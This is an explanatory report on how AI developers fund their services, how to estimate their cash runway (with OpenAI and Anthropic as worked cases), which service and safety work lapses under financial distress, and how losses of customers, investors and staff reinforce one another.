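# Keeping service and safety work going when an AI developer loses customers and investment

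## What an AI developer has to keep running, and for whom

An AI developer trains AI models or runs them as a service for others. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. Such a company answers customers' requests day and night, and it also does work that customers never see, such as watching for misuse and guarding its models against theft. All of this costs money every month, so a developer that is losing customers, funding and staff may let some of it lapse well before the company formally fails. Character.AI, a chatbot company with more than 20 million monthly users, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and announced that it would close its platform if no buyer would run it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

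### Training a model and serving it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of many simple linked units. Each link has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training sets these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, developers first feed the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. They then refine it with smaller sets of examples and with feedback on its answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which the developer spends before any customer uses it.

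Serving, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model to answer a user. The weights don't change, but the chips have to do new calculations for every answer, and more of them when the model reasons at length before replying. With most other software, by contrast, one more user costs the company almost nothing once the program is written.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model, and spent about $4 billion of it on computing to serve users. That left a gross margin (the share of revenue that remains after the direct cost of delivery) of around 30%, compared with 60 to 80% for a typical software company. The paper also calculates that 40 to 50% of OpenAI's serving costs in 2025 came from users who paid nothing, so gaining users can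 increase a developer's losses.

The margin can improve quickly, though. Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and an estimated 85 cents a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Training and serving compete for the same machines. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak customer demand, a source told Axios for *AI's compute wars* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer that cannot pay the rent may still have the weights of a good model but no hardware to run it on.

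### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Businesses usually pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, while individuals tend to pay a monthly subscription. Income from per-token use can fall as fast as customers can leave, and it made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Two customers reportedly accounted for about a fifth of the total, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, only 8.5% of the product's weekly users, and that the company also began selling advertising in 2026.

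Customers' payments do not cover everything the largest developers want to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the cost of their planned computing projects at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond current profits. The difference has to come from investors, who buy shares, and from lenders. Convertible notes are a mix of the two, since they are loans that the holder can swap for shares.

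Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic cloud computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and offer products that compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic. In a dispute with one of these companies, Anthropic could lose computing power and sales at the same time.

Most of the money goes to computing and staff. The table compares Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose published accounts Epoch AI has broken down.

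| Developer and period | Revenue | Computing for training, research and internal use | Computing for serving users | Staff and all other operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | at least $5.9 billion | up to $3.0 billion | about $8.0 billion |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | $134 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | $120 million |

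All three used far more computing to make models than to serve them. Staff alone cost MiniMax $48 million and Z.ai $72 million. The largest developers give much of their pay in shares. Sevilla and colleagues attributed roughly $1.2 billion of staff costs to running OpenAI's services during GPT-5's four months, including about $1 billion in stock. Paying in shares saves cash, which helps a developer as long as its employees think the shares are worth having.

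Computing is harder to cut than the table might suggest because developers sign compute commitments in advance, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity whether or not they use it. Anthropic has to reserve much of its capacity years before it knows what customers will want, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It owes Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. It can leave those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Its deal with SpaceXAI is more flexible, since either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

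Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals would average $103 billion a year at full delivery, more than twice its annualized revenue in spring 2026. That revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, so the gap doesn't by itself predict trouble. But if growth stopped, customers could cut their spending within the month, while Anthropic could not cut most of its own that quickly.

### Who depends on the service

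Consumers are the largest group by far. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reported that ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users. If a chatbot shut down suddenly, most of its users could switch to a rival the same day, but they would lose their saved conversations and whatever the service had learned about their preferences. People who have spent years with one AI companion or one invented world would lose more. Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* (2026) advised users to export their data but cautioned that a downloaded copy may not preserve the interactive experience or the way a favorite character behaves.

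Businesses use a model in their own products through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. When the model stops responding, the products that depend on it, such as support desks, coding tools and document checkers, stop working too. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that banks and other regulated firms mainly check whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented. A firm can pass these checks and still have no rehearsed plan for operating without its supplier.

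Shelby also describes a failure he calls silent degradation, which is harder to spot than an outage. The supplier changes the model, or the firm's own customers change, and the answers get steadily worse while still arriving on time and in the right format. Monitoring that checks only whether the service responds won't detect this. A developer that is saving money could plausibly cause this problem for its customers some time before it cuts them off.

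The businesses have their own users, who have no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it. Some of these users depend on services that are dangerous to interrupt. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer discovers misuse and limits the number of requests each customer may send. The developer exempts pre-approved customers in emergency services and energy, and contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss switching to a fallback system. Even this partial interruption requires an up-to-date list of those customers and staff to contact them.

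The newest people to depend on an AI developer are those who have given an AI agent access to their accounts. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that read a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites with saved passwords and pay for purchases once the user approves. Some take on continuing jobs, such as following up with sales prospects or checking department budgets at the end of the month. If the service stopped overnight, these jobs would stop halfway, and the user might not know which ones were unfinished. Users also usually grant an agent access to their mailbox through the mail provider, so the permission may stay valid after the agent is gone, until they withdraw it.

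### The safety work behind the service

Safeguards are the filters, monitoring, access rules and trained refusals that limit harm from a model in use. Safety maintenance is the continuing work that keeps them effective. O'Brien and colleagues give two reasons why dangers turn up after release. Testers miss some that appear only when a model interacts with real users and other systems, and people later find ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. Attackers also keep trying to get around safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

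| Task | What the work consists of | What happens when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring | Watching how people use the model and passing serious cases to someone who can act | Abusers keep their accounts, and nobody notices a new kind of misuse |
| Updating filters | Adapting the software that blocks harmful requests and answers | The filters go on blocking old attacks while new ones get through |
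| Incident response | Limiting or withdrawing a model when something goes wrong, then repairing it | A known problem continues because nobody is on duty to deal with it |
| Security of the weights | Controlling who can reach the weights and copy them | A thief can take the model and run it where nobody is watching |
| Testing before release | Looking for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in each new version | The public finds the problems first |
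| Alignment research | Working out how to make models act as their developers intend | Newer, more capable models go out with methods meant for weaker ones |
| Records and reports | Keeping logs and test results, and telling authorities about incidents | Investigators cannot reconstruct what happened, and authorities hear late or never |

Some of these lapses show much sooner than others. If monitoring stops, harm can follow the same day, but a developer could drop alignment research for months without any customer noticing.

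When an incident occurs, a developer can shut the model down or combine milder measures. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, removing features or filtering outputs, and forbidding certain uses. All of these require the developer to control access to the model. Once weights are published or stolen, nobody can recall them, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards more easily and use the model unmonitored. Someone therefore has to guard a chatbot's weights and records even after the service has closed and there are no users left to monitor.

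Safety work can also delay the next product and the income from it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

### A shortage of cash and a business that cannot pay its way

Runway is how long a company's cash will last at its present rate of loss, calculated by dividing cash in hand by monthly cash loss. A developer with $120 million in cash that loses $10 million a month has a runway of twelve months. Cash loss can differ greatly from the net loss a company reports. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because the company's rising value made its convertible notes worth more to their holders. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used,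 partly because of the timing of payments.

A company with a sound business can still run short of cash, for example if a large bill is due in March and its customers pay in May. A loan solves that problem. Another company may have cash in the bank but spend more on each month's business than customers will ever pay for it. A loan lets that company operate for longer but leaves it with a bigger debt.

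It is unusually hard to tell which of these applies to an AI developer. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 earned OpenAI roughly $2 billion after computing costs. Salaries, marketing and administration used up about all of that. Research and development in the four months before the launch had cost around $5 billion more. On those figures, OpenAI could cover the cost of running its models but not of developing them. It could not simply have stopped development, because a competitor had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months and customers move to better models. Sevilla and colleagues do not consider such losses alarming in themselves, as long as investors expect the next models to earn far more.

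So the judgment depends on a forecast, and investors have been willing to make optimistic ones. MiniMax spent about six times its revenue in the period shown above and Z.ai nearly twelve times, and both sold shares to the public in January 2026. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

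Forecasts can change suddenly in a run, when customers, investors, staff or suppliers leave because they expect others to leave. A run can exhaust the cash of a previously sound company. A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due or owes more than it owns.

A company in the United States that is insolvent, or heading that way, can ask for protection under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code. The company normally stays in charge of its business while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. According to U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, it may borrow new money if the court approves, and an automatic stay stops creditors from collecting debts that arose before the filing. The company still has to find the money for computing it uses after the filing.

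A developer in trouble can end up in one of four ways, with or without a bankruptcy court:

- Recovery: new money arrives or customers come back, and the same company carries on.
- Sale: another company buys the business and keeps the service going, or buys only the technology and lets the service close.
- Wind-down: the developer plans its own closure, ends the service in stages, gives customers time to move and settles what it owes.
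- Abrupt stop: the money runs out or the cloud supplier cuts off an unpaid account, and the service disappears without notice, perhaps with nobody left on the payroll to secure the weights.

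## How to estimate how long a developer can keep operating

The time a developer has left largely determines which of these endings it reaches. Finding a buyer or moving customers elsewhere takes months, and a company that notices too late that it is running out of cash may have to stop operating. An outsider can estimate the time left from a small set of figures, but private companies publish few of them, and the figures that make headlines are often the wrong ones.

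### The calculation

1. Cash. Count money in the bank and investments that the company could sell within weeks. Leave out money that investors have promised but not yet paid.
2. Monthly cash loss. Subtract the cash coming in from the cash going out, over the latest quarter if possible, because a yearly average hides a recent rise.
3. Compute commitments. For each contract, find the monthly payment, the date it starts and whether the developer can cancel.
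4. Debts falling due. A loan that the company must repay before its cash runs out shortens the runway. Holders of convertible notes will usually take shares while the company's value is rising, but they may want their money back if it falls.
5. Dependence on a few customers. Find out how much of the revenue comes from the largest ones, and whether their contracts commit them to keep spending.

A listed company has to publish most of this. For a private company, some of the evidence is in its suppliers' filings. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found an Anthropic contract worth $1.25 billion a month in SpaceX's prospectus (the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public). But filings can omit large contracts. Anthropic's $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its filings.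 Contracts also change, and by October 2026 Anthropic's arrangements with SpaceXAI had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Runway is C / L, where C is cash and L is monthly cash loss. The next step is to repeat the sum with revenue 20% lower and no new investment:

stressed runway = C / (L + 0.2 × s × V)

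Here V is monthly revenue and s is the share of each lost dollar of revenue that the developer cannot save by serving fewer requests. If it has to pay for its computers whether it uses them or not, s is 1. If it can hand back unused capacity, s is closer to its gross margin. If the developer with $120 million in cash and a $10 million monthly loss has monthly revenue of $15 million, a 20% fall in revenue increases that loss by up to $3 million, which would cut its runway from twelve months to about nine.

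Revenue can fall that much even if no customers leave. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI had cut prices fivefold in July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Unless lower prices increase use, a 20% cut across all products reduces revenue by a fifth without lowering the cost of serving customers.

Even the stressed figure is an upper limit. A company has to stop operating before its cash runs out if it wants to pay its staff for the final month, and a lender may be able to demand early repayment if the company breaks the terms of a loan.

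### OpenAI's runway in late 2026

OpenAI is private, so its figures come from reporters who have seen its presentations or talked to its investors. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) puts its cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September 2026. OpenAI was on course to lose $45 billion in cash during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

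Xataka's *OpenAI va camino de gastar 45.000 millones de dólares este año* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. The company's adjusted figure is $10.9 billion, which is a better guide to how long its cash will last because paying in shares uses no cash. Four such quarters would total about $44 billion, close to the reported cash loss for the year.

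Each row below starts from $100 billion at the end of September 2026 and assumes no new investment.

| Assumption | Monthly cash loss | Runway | Cash gone by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate for 2026 | $3.8 billion | 27 months | end of 2028 |
| Possible rate in the second half of 2026 | $5.4 billion | 18 months | spring 2028 |
| OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | $3.3 billion | 30 months | spring 2029 |
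| 2027 forecast, revenue 20% lower, serving costs fall too | $4.2 billion | 24 months | autumn 2028 |
| 2027 forecast, revenue 20% lower, no costs saved | $5.1 billion | 20 months | late spring 2028 |
| 2027 costs as planned, revenue stuck at its late 2026 level | $7.8 billion | 13 months | autumn 2027 |

The second row is a guess at the recent rate. OpenAI had planned to lose $25 billion in 2026, and its spending jumped in the second half. If the first half went to plan, the whole $20 billion overrun came in the last six months.

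The stressed rows start from the company's forecast that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, so a 20% shortfall is $21 billion. Where serving costs also fall, the calculation uses a 52% gross margin, the low end of the range OpenAI expected for coming years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The last row gives a rough idea of how heavily the plan relies on growth, but it is not a realistic prediction, because OpenAI would cut its spending long before the money ran out.

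OpenAI's forecasts of its own cash loss have been poor. The Decoder reported that the forecast loss for 2026 rose from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $17 billion later that year and $25 billion in early 2026. The latest estimate is $45 billion. The forecast loss for 2027 has recently fallen from $57 billion to $40 billion, while the revenue forecast for that year rose from about $62 billion to $105 billion. OpenAI's revenue forecasts have been more accurate. In 2025 it took in $13.1 billion, $100 million more than it had expected.

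Two of the five steps remain incomplete. The table leaves out debt repayments because a private company doesn't have to publish their dates. OpenAI also doesn't publish how much it earns from its largest customers. Nearly 100 million paying ChatGPT users spread the risk, but *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that most of the revenue now comes from businesses.

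### Trouble raising money is not insolvency

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie, citing the Financial Times. By early November it had raised about $11 billion, and it gave investors more time to join (ynet, 2026). A later count put the total at around $15 billion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one adviser to wealthy clients said none of them wanted to take part.

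The $10 billion cut in the target equals less than three months of cash use at the average rate for 2026. The $15 billion already raised adds four months to the runways in the table.

A company can have trouble raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and still be solvent. OpenAI had raised a record $122 billion in March at a valuation of about $852 billion, so nine months later it was asking investors to accept a valuation almost 50% higher. A $20 billion investment buys 1.6% of the company at $1.25 trillion and would buy about 2.3% at the March valuation. If OpenAI accepted a lower valuation, it would have the same cash, but its current shareholders would own a slightly smaller part of a less valuable company. Raising money was also harder because technology shares were falling and Anthropic had just raised a huge sum from many of the same investors.

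The fundraising does matter over a longer period. In July OpenAI showed investors a projection of negative $278 billion in free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on equipment and buildings) between 2026 and 2030, which is far more than it holds. It has no rating from the main credit agencies, which makes borrowing more expensive, and it has delayed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. Tom's Hardware concluded that a slightly disappointing round doesn't threaten OpenAI's existence, while TechCentral.ie described a constant inflow of capital as necessary. They can both be right, because the first assessment is about the coming year and the second is about the rest of the decade.

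In response to the Financial Times, OpenAI said that its annualized revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter, that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled, and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. TechCentral.ie instead reported that the number of business customers had doubled, which is a different measure.

The 70% rise in annualized revenue fits the other reports fairly well, even though quarterly revenue rose by only about 50%. Annualized revenue is revenue from a short recent period, often one month, scaled up to a year. If OpenAI's rose by 70% to $50 billion over the quarter, it started at about $29 billion and averaged roughly $40 billion. A quarter of that average is $10 billion, which matches the quarterly revenue the company reported.

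The forecast for the next quarter is harder to reconcile with the reply. OpenAI expected $13 billion in the last three months of 2026, but three months at the September rate would bring in $12.5 billion. Its forecast therefore implied that growth would almost stop for a while, and that average monthly revenue in 2027 would then be about twice the September level. The third row of the table is for readers who accept that jump without further evidence, and the fifth is for those who don't.

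### Anthropic, using its prospectus

Anthropic had a net loss of $42.0 billion in 2025 and $104.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These losses look much worse than OpenAI's operating losses, but $94.3 billion of the 2026 figure came from changes in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes. Its operations lost $8.1 billion in 2025, made $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third. Over the first nine months of 2026, they brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, as ynet reported, so C / L gives no end date.

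Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It had therefore used up $9.4 billion in total, about as much as OpenAI loses in ten or eleven weeks.

In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange at $83 a share. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reported a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion and included in the $107.3 billion total $26 billion from a private sale to companies such as Google and Nvidia. Anthropic's seven co-founders sold 23.6 million of their own shares in the offering, worth nearly $2 billion, and the company receives nothing from such sales, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That leaves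 Anthropic about $105 billion before fees. Adding this to the June figures gives it around $237 billion.

A 20% fall in revenue would have cost Anthropic $3.4 billion in the third quarter. Its operations generated about $2.6 billion of cash that quarter, so they would have used $0.8 billion instead, a trivial amount compared with its reserves. The payments it has agreed to make later are a greater risk.

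The published totals for those commitments vary widely:

- $417 billion is the amount Yeni Şafak gives for firm agreements to rent chips and servers since late 2025. The total nearly doubles with contracts that Anthropic can cancel or is still planning.
- $518 billion comes from an earlier draft of the prospectus. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) describes it as spending for the coming year. That is almost certainly a mistake, since the largest contracts run for seven to ten years. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, describes it as computing that Anthropic largely cannot cancel.
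- $807 billion is a New York Times tally that The Indian Express cites. It includes agreements whose final cost depends on conditions, such as how much capacity suppliers deliver.
- $895.4 billion is the total of purchase commitments and leases at the end of September, from the revised prospectus.

These totals can't go straight into a runway calculation, which needs the payments due each month, but a rough stress test is still possible. Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average at full delivery, and staff and other costs were running at about $16 billion a year in early 2026. If the five deals replaced all its present computing and revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would lose about $51 billion a year, and its $237 billion would last about four and a half years. With revenue 20% lower, it would last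 a little over three and a half. From early 2027, Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice, which could save it up to $37 billion a year.

In its list of risks, Anthropic also warns that slower growth could strain its cash and make it more likely to default on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. A lender would see some risk in that rating, but Anthropic at least has one, unlike OpenAI.

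Anthropic has many customers, but the five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than 10%. Many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times. If all five left, the damage would be greater than in the 20% test. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported that Anthropic also made 48% of its first-half revenue through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023.

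Anthropic tells investors that its safety choices may reduce its business. It warns in the prospectus that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer limits, according to Yeni Şafak. Slower improvement could quickly hurt sales, because more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

Anthropic has already had one costly dispute with the US government. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld a designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Government contracts made up less than 2% of its revenue, but the company says the dispute could also put off commercial customers.

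These warnings show that Anthropic sees a conflict between safety and sales, but they don't show how much in sales it would give up for safety. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. thezvi even thinks Anthropic uses the document to play down how much it is willing to give up for safety, to look like a normal company.

### Figures and events that mislead

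Annualized revenue has caused the most confusion. Landymore reported that in September 2026 OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. According to Axios, the earlier $70 billion figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the drop did not mean that OpenAI had lost $20 billion of business in a month.

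If a business pays $100 for a model through a cloud marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and a $20 cost. For some of its partner sales, OpenAI would record only the $80 it receives. Both end up with the same cash. Since almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces, the difference in method exaggerates its lead over OpenAI by an amount outsiders can't easily work out. Cash received is safer for comparing developers. Anyone who has only an annualized figure should at least ask which month it comes from and how the company treated partner sales.

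Growth can shorten a developer's runway, so record user numbers don't rule out a worsening cash position. In 2025 demand for OpenAI's services exceeded the company's expectations, so it had to buy extra computing at short notice and at higher prices, according to The Decoder. Its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in a year when its revenue more than tripled.

Outages are a poor guide too, because customers can easily mistake them for a sign that a supplier is cutting corners. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analyzed problems that US users reported on its Downdetector website between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. It counted a day as a major disruption when a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* puts the number of such days across four AI services at six in the first quarter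 of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

As a measure of financial health, these counts would have ranked the two largest developers in the wrong order. Claude's disruptions clustered around surges in demand and new model releases, in a half-year when Anthropic's revenue was fourteen times its level a year earlier. Ookla called Claude "the clearest example of scale-up volatility" (quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*). The measure also tends to count against services that have grown quickly. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median and made the threshold of ten times that median easier to cross. ChatGPT had the largest single spikes, including about 68,000 reports on one day in December 2025, but its median was much higher.

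Some outages have causes outside the developer. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud service disrupted AI services that depend on it and led to more than 315,000 US outage reports. Before treating an outage as a warning sign, a customer should check whether use was rising at the time and whether the developer's cloud provider was also down. Repeated failures while use is flat or falling would be more worrying, particularly if the developer has stopped explaining them.

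## How losses of customers, money and staff feed on each other

Customers, investors, staff and suppliers consider a developer's prospects before deciding what to do, and their decisions then change those prospects. A runway calculation leaves this out because it treats next month's loss as independent of how much cash is left. A developer that appears to have enough cash for a year may therefore run out sooner. Economists have studied this problem in banks, carmakers and small industrial firms since the 1980s. There is less evidence on AI developers, and in one prominent counterexample from 2026, Anthropic lost its work for the Pentagon and kept growing.

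### Customers who fear losing their supplier

A business that builds a product on an AI model spends money writing software around it, testing the results and training staff. It recovers that money only if the developer stays in business for long enough. If the business hears of the developer's heavy losses and chooses a rival, the developer earns less and its losses grow, which gives the next customer a stronger reason to stay away.

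In 1984, the economist Sheridan Titman argued that when owners and lenders decide whether to close a company, they consider their own losses and ignore those of its customers. Customers foresee this, so they pay less or buy elsewhere while the company is still operating. Suppose a customer would have to spend $2 million rebuilding its product if the developer closed. If the customer puts the chance of closure at 10%, it has reason to want a $200,000 discount. At 40%, the discount would have to be $800,000, and the customer may find it simpler to choose another supplier.

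*Corporate Leverage and Product Differentiation Strategy* (Arping and Lóránth, 2002) summarizes Titman's argument that companies selling durable products that need service will borrow relatively little, because low debt reassures customers that nobody will close the company while it is worth keeping. The paper illustrates customers' fear of closure with Apple, which made record losses in the mid-1990s. Apple cut its prices aggressively, but its share of the world computer market fell from 8.2% in the last quarter of 1995 to 7.1% in the next quarter, and Mac sales fell by 27% from 1996 to 1997. Apple also warned that software makers who doubted its future might write for Windows instead, which would have made the Mac less useful to its remaining customers.

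Apple may have lost some of those sales simply because buyers preferred other computers. Hortacsu, Matvos and colleagues (2011), in *Is an Automaker's Road to Bankruptcy Paved with Customers' Beliefs?*, modeled a carmaker whose buyers care whether it will stay in business, and matched the model to the bankruptcy of General Motors. They found that such a carmaker can have more than one stable outcome, depending on what buyers believe. In 2013, four of the same economists tested the underlying idea on used cars sold at wholesale auctions, which make it easier to separate fear of bankruptcy from dislike of the product. They measured each manufacturer's financial distress by the price of insurance against its defaulting on its debts.

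When that insurance became more expensive, the manufacturer's used cars sold for less. Prices fell most for cars with many years of use left, whose owners would need spare parts and warranty repairs for longest. The manufacturer had already built these cars, so a decline in its current work could not explain the fall. The economists estimated that the cost to General Motors and Ford occasionally exceeded the tax they saved by borrowing.

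Business customers also buy less from suppliers in financial distress. *Indirect Costs of Financial Distress* compares what the same client bought from different suppliers, so a slump in the client's own business can't explain the differences. The study used falls in local property prices, which did more harm to suppliers that owned more real estate or had more debt. After these falls, clients cut their purchases from distressed suppliers by an additional 13%. The cut was larger where switching suppliers was easy and the goods were less specialized.

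Opler and Titman's 1994 research, cited by Arping and Lóránth, seems to contradict this. In industry downturns, heavily indebted firms lost market share to competitors with less debt, and their sales fell most when their products were specialized and needed a lot of service. Both results can be right if existing customers behave differently from new ones. Customers who already depend on a specialized product find it hard to leave, but those still choosing have good reason to avoid becoming dependent.

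This suggests that an AI developer would lose new business contracts before consumer subscriptions. Someone who uses a chatbot for quick questions can switch on the day it closes and gains little by leaving early. A bank about to spend a year building on the developer's model has much more to lose. Businesses that already use the model through an API fall in between, since some can change supplier with a few days' work and others would have to rebuild and retest a whole product.

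### Investors, lenders and cloud suppliers

An outside investor often can't tell whether a developer's next model will be good. Customers have at least tested the current one, so investors may take their departure as a sign that the technology is poor. The developer then has to accept a lower valuation or a smaller investment, and it has less to spend on the next model. News that it is struggling to raise money can also worry customers.

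The standard theory of runs comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). In its model, a bank invests its customers' deposits in projects that pay well if they run for two periods. If the bank has to stop a project after one period, it gets back only what it invested. The bank promises anyone who withdraws early slightly more than they deposited, and pays people in the order they ask until its money runs out.

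Suppose 100 people deposit $1 each. A completed project returns $1.50 for each dollar, and anyone who withdraws early receives $1.10. If a fraction f of depositors withdraw early, each person who waits receives:

1.50 × (1 − 1.10 × f) / (1 − f)

If 20 people need their money early, the others get about $1.46 each by waiting, so they wait. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can pay only about 90 people in full, and anyone who waits gets nothing. A depositor who expects more than roughly 73% of depositors to withdraw does better to withdraw too, even if they don't need the money and the bank's projects are sound.

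Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no depositor can do better by acting differently from the rest. Diamond and Dybvig concluded that a run can make a healthy bank fail, and that almost anything that changes depositors' expectations can start one.

A run on an AI developer should be slower than a run on a bank. Its shareholders can't demand their money back, though they can refuse to invest more. Most customers who leave stop future payments but don't take cash out of the company. The closest equivalents to depositors are lenders who can demand early repayment and suppliers who can change their payment terms.

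Cloud suppliers matter most because computing is such a large cost. A supplier that bills after the end of the month is in effect lending the developer that month's computing. If the supplier starts to doubt it will be paid, it can ask for payment in advance. The developer's annual costs stay the same, but it has to pay the old bills and the new ones at about the same time. This shortens its runway, and other suppliers that hear about the change may ask for the same terms.

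Early in 2026, Marcus's *OpenAI is probably toast* predicted this kind of run at OpenAI. The chipmaker Nvidia had pulled back from a $100 billion pledge, and the Japanese investor SoftBank seemed hesitant. Marcus expected other investors to wonder what Nvidia and SoftBank knew, and thought staff would leave for competitors if funding stopped. But OpenAI completed a record funding round in March.

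Blakeley (2026) made a similar argument in *OpenAI's doom loop* in December, when the company's latest funding round was going slowly. Blakeley argues that investors tend to follow one another, so once some turn on a company, raising money becomes harder and more expensive, which adds to its losses. The March round shows that one or two large investors can hesitate without starting a run. The slower autumn round fits Blakeley's account better, but OpenAI's quarterly revenue had just risen by about half, which is hard to reconcile with customers leaving in large numbers.

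### Staff and the quality of the model

Employees learn about a company's troubles early, and those with the best prospects elsewhere can leave most easily. The strongest evidence comes from *Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021), which pairs each of 2,448 Swedish firms that filed for bankruptcy or reorganization between 2003 and 2011 with a similar firm in the same industry that did not file. Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service, so the researchers had scores for each man's reasoning and for traits such as persistence and initiative. They defined top talent as the highest-scoring 5% of these men at each firm.

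As bankruptcy approached, the yearly chance that a worker would leave rose by 6.7 percentage points, measured against the firm's own earlier years and against the matched firms. The increase began about three years before the filing and was 4.2 points larger for top talent. The study's headline figure, that the most skilled are about 65% more likely to leave, comes from dividing 4.2 by 6.7. It means the increase was that much larger for them, not that 65% of them left.

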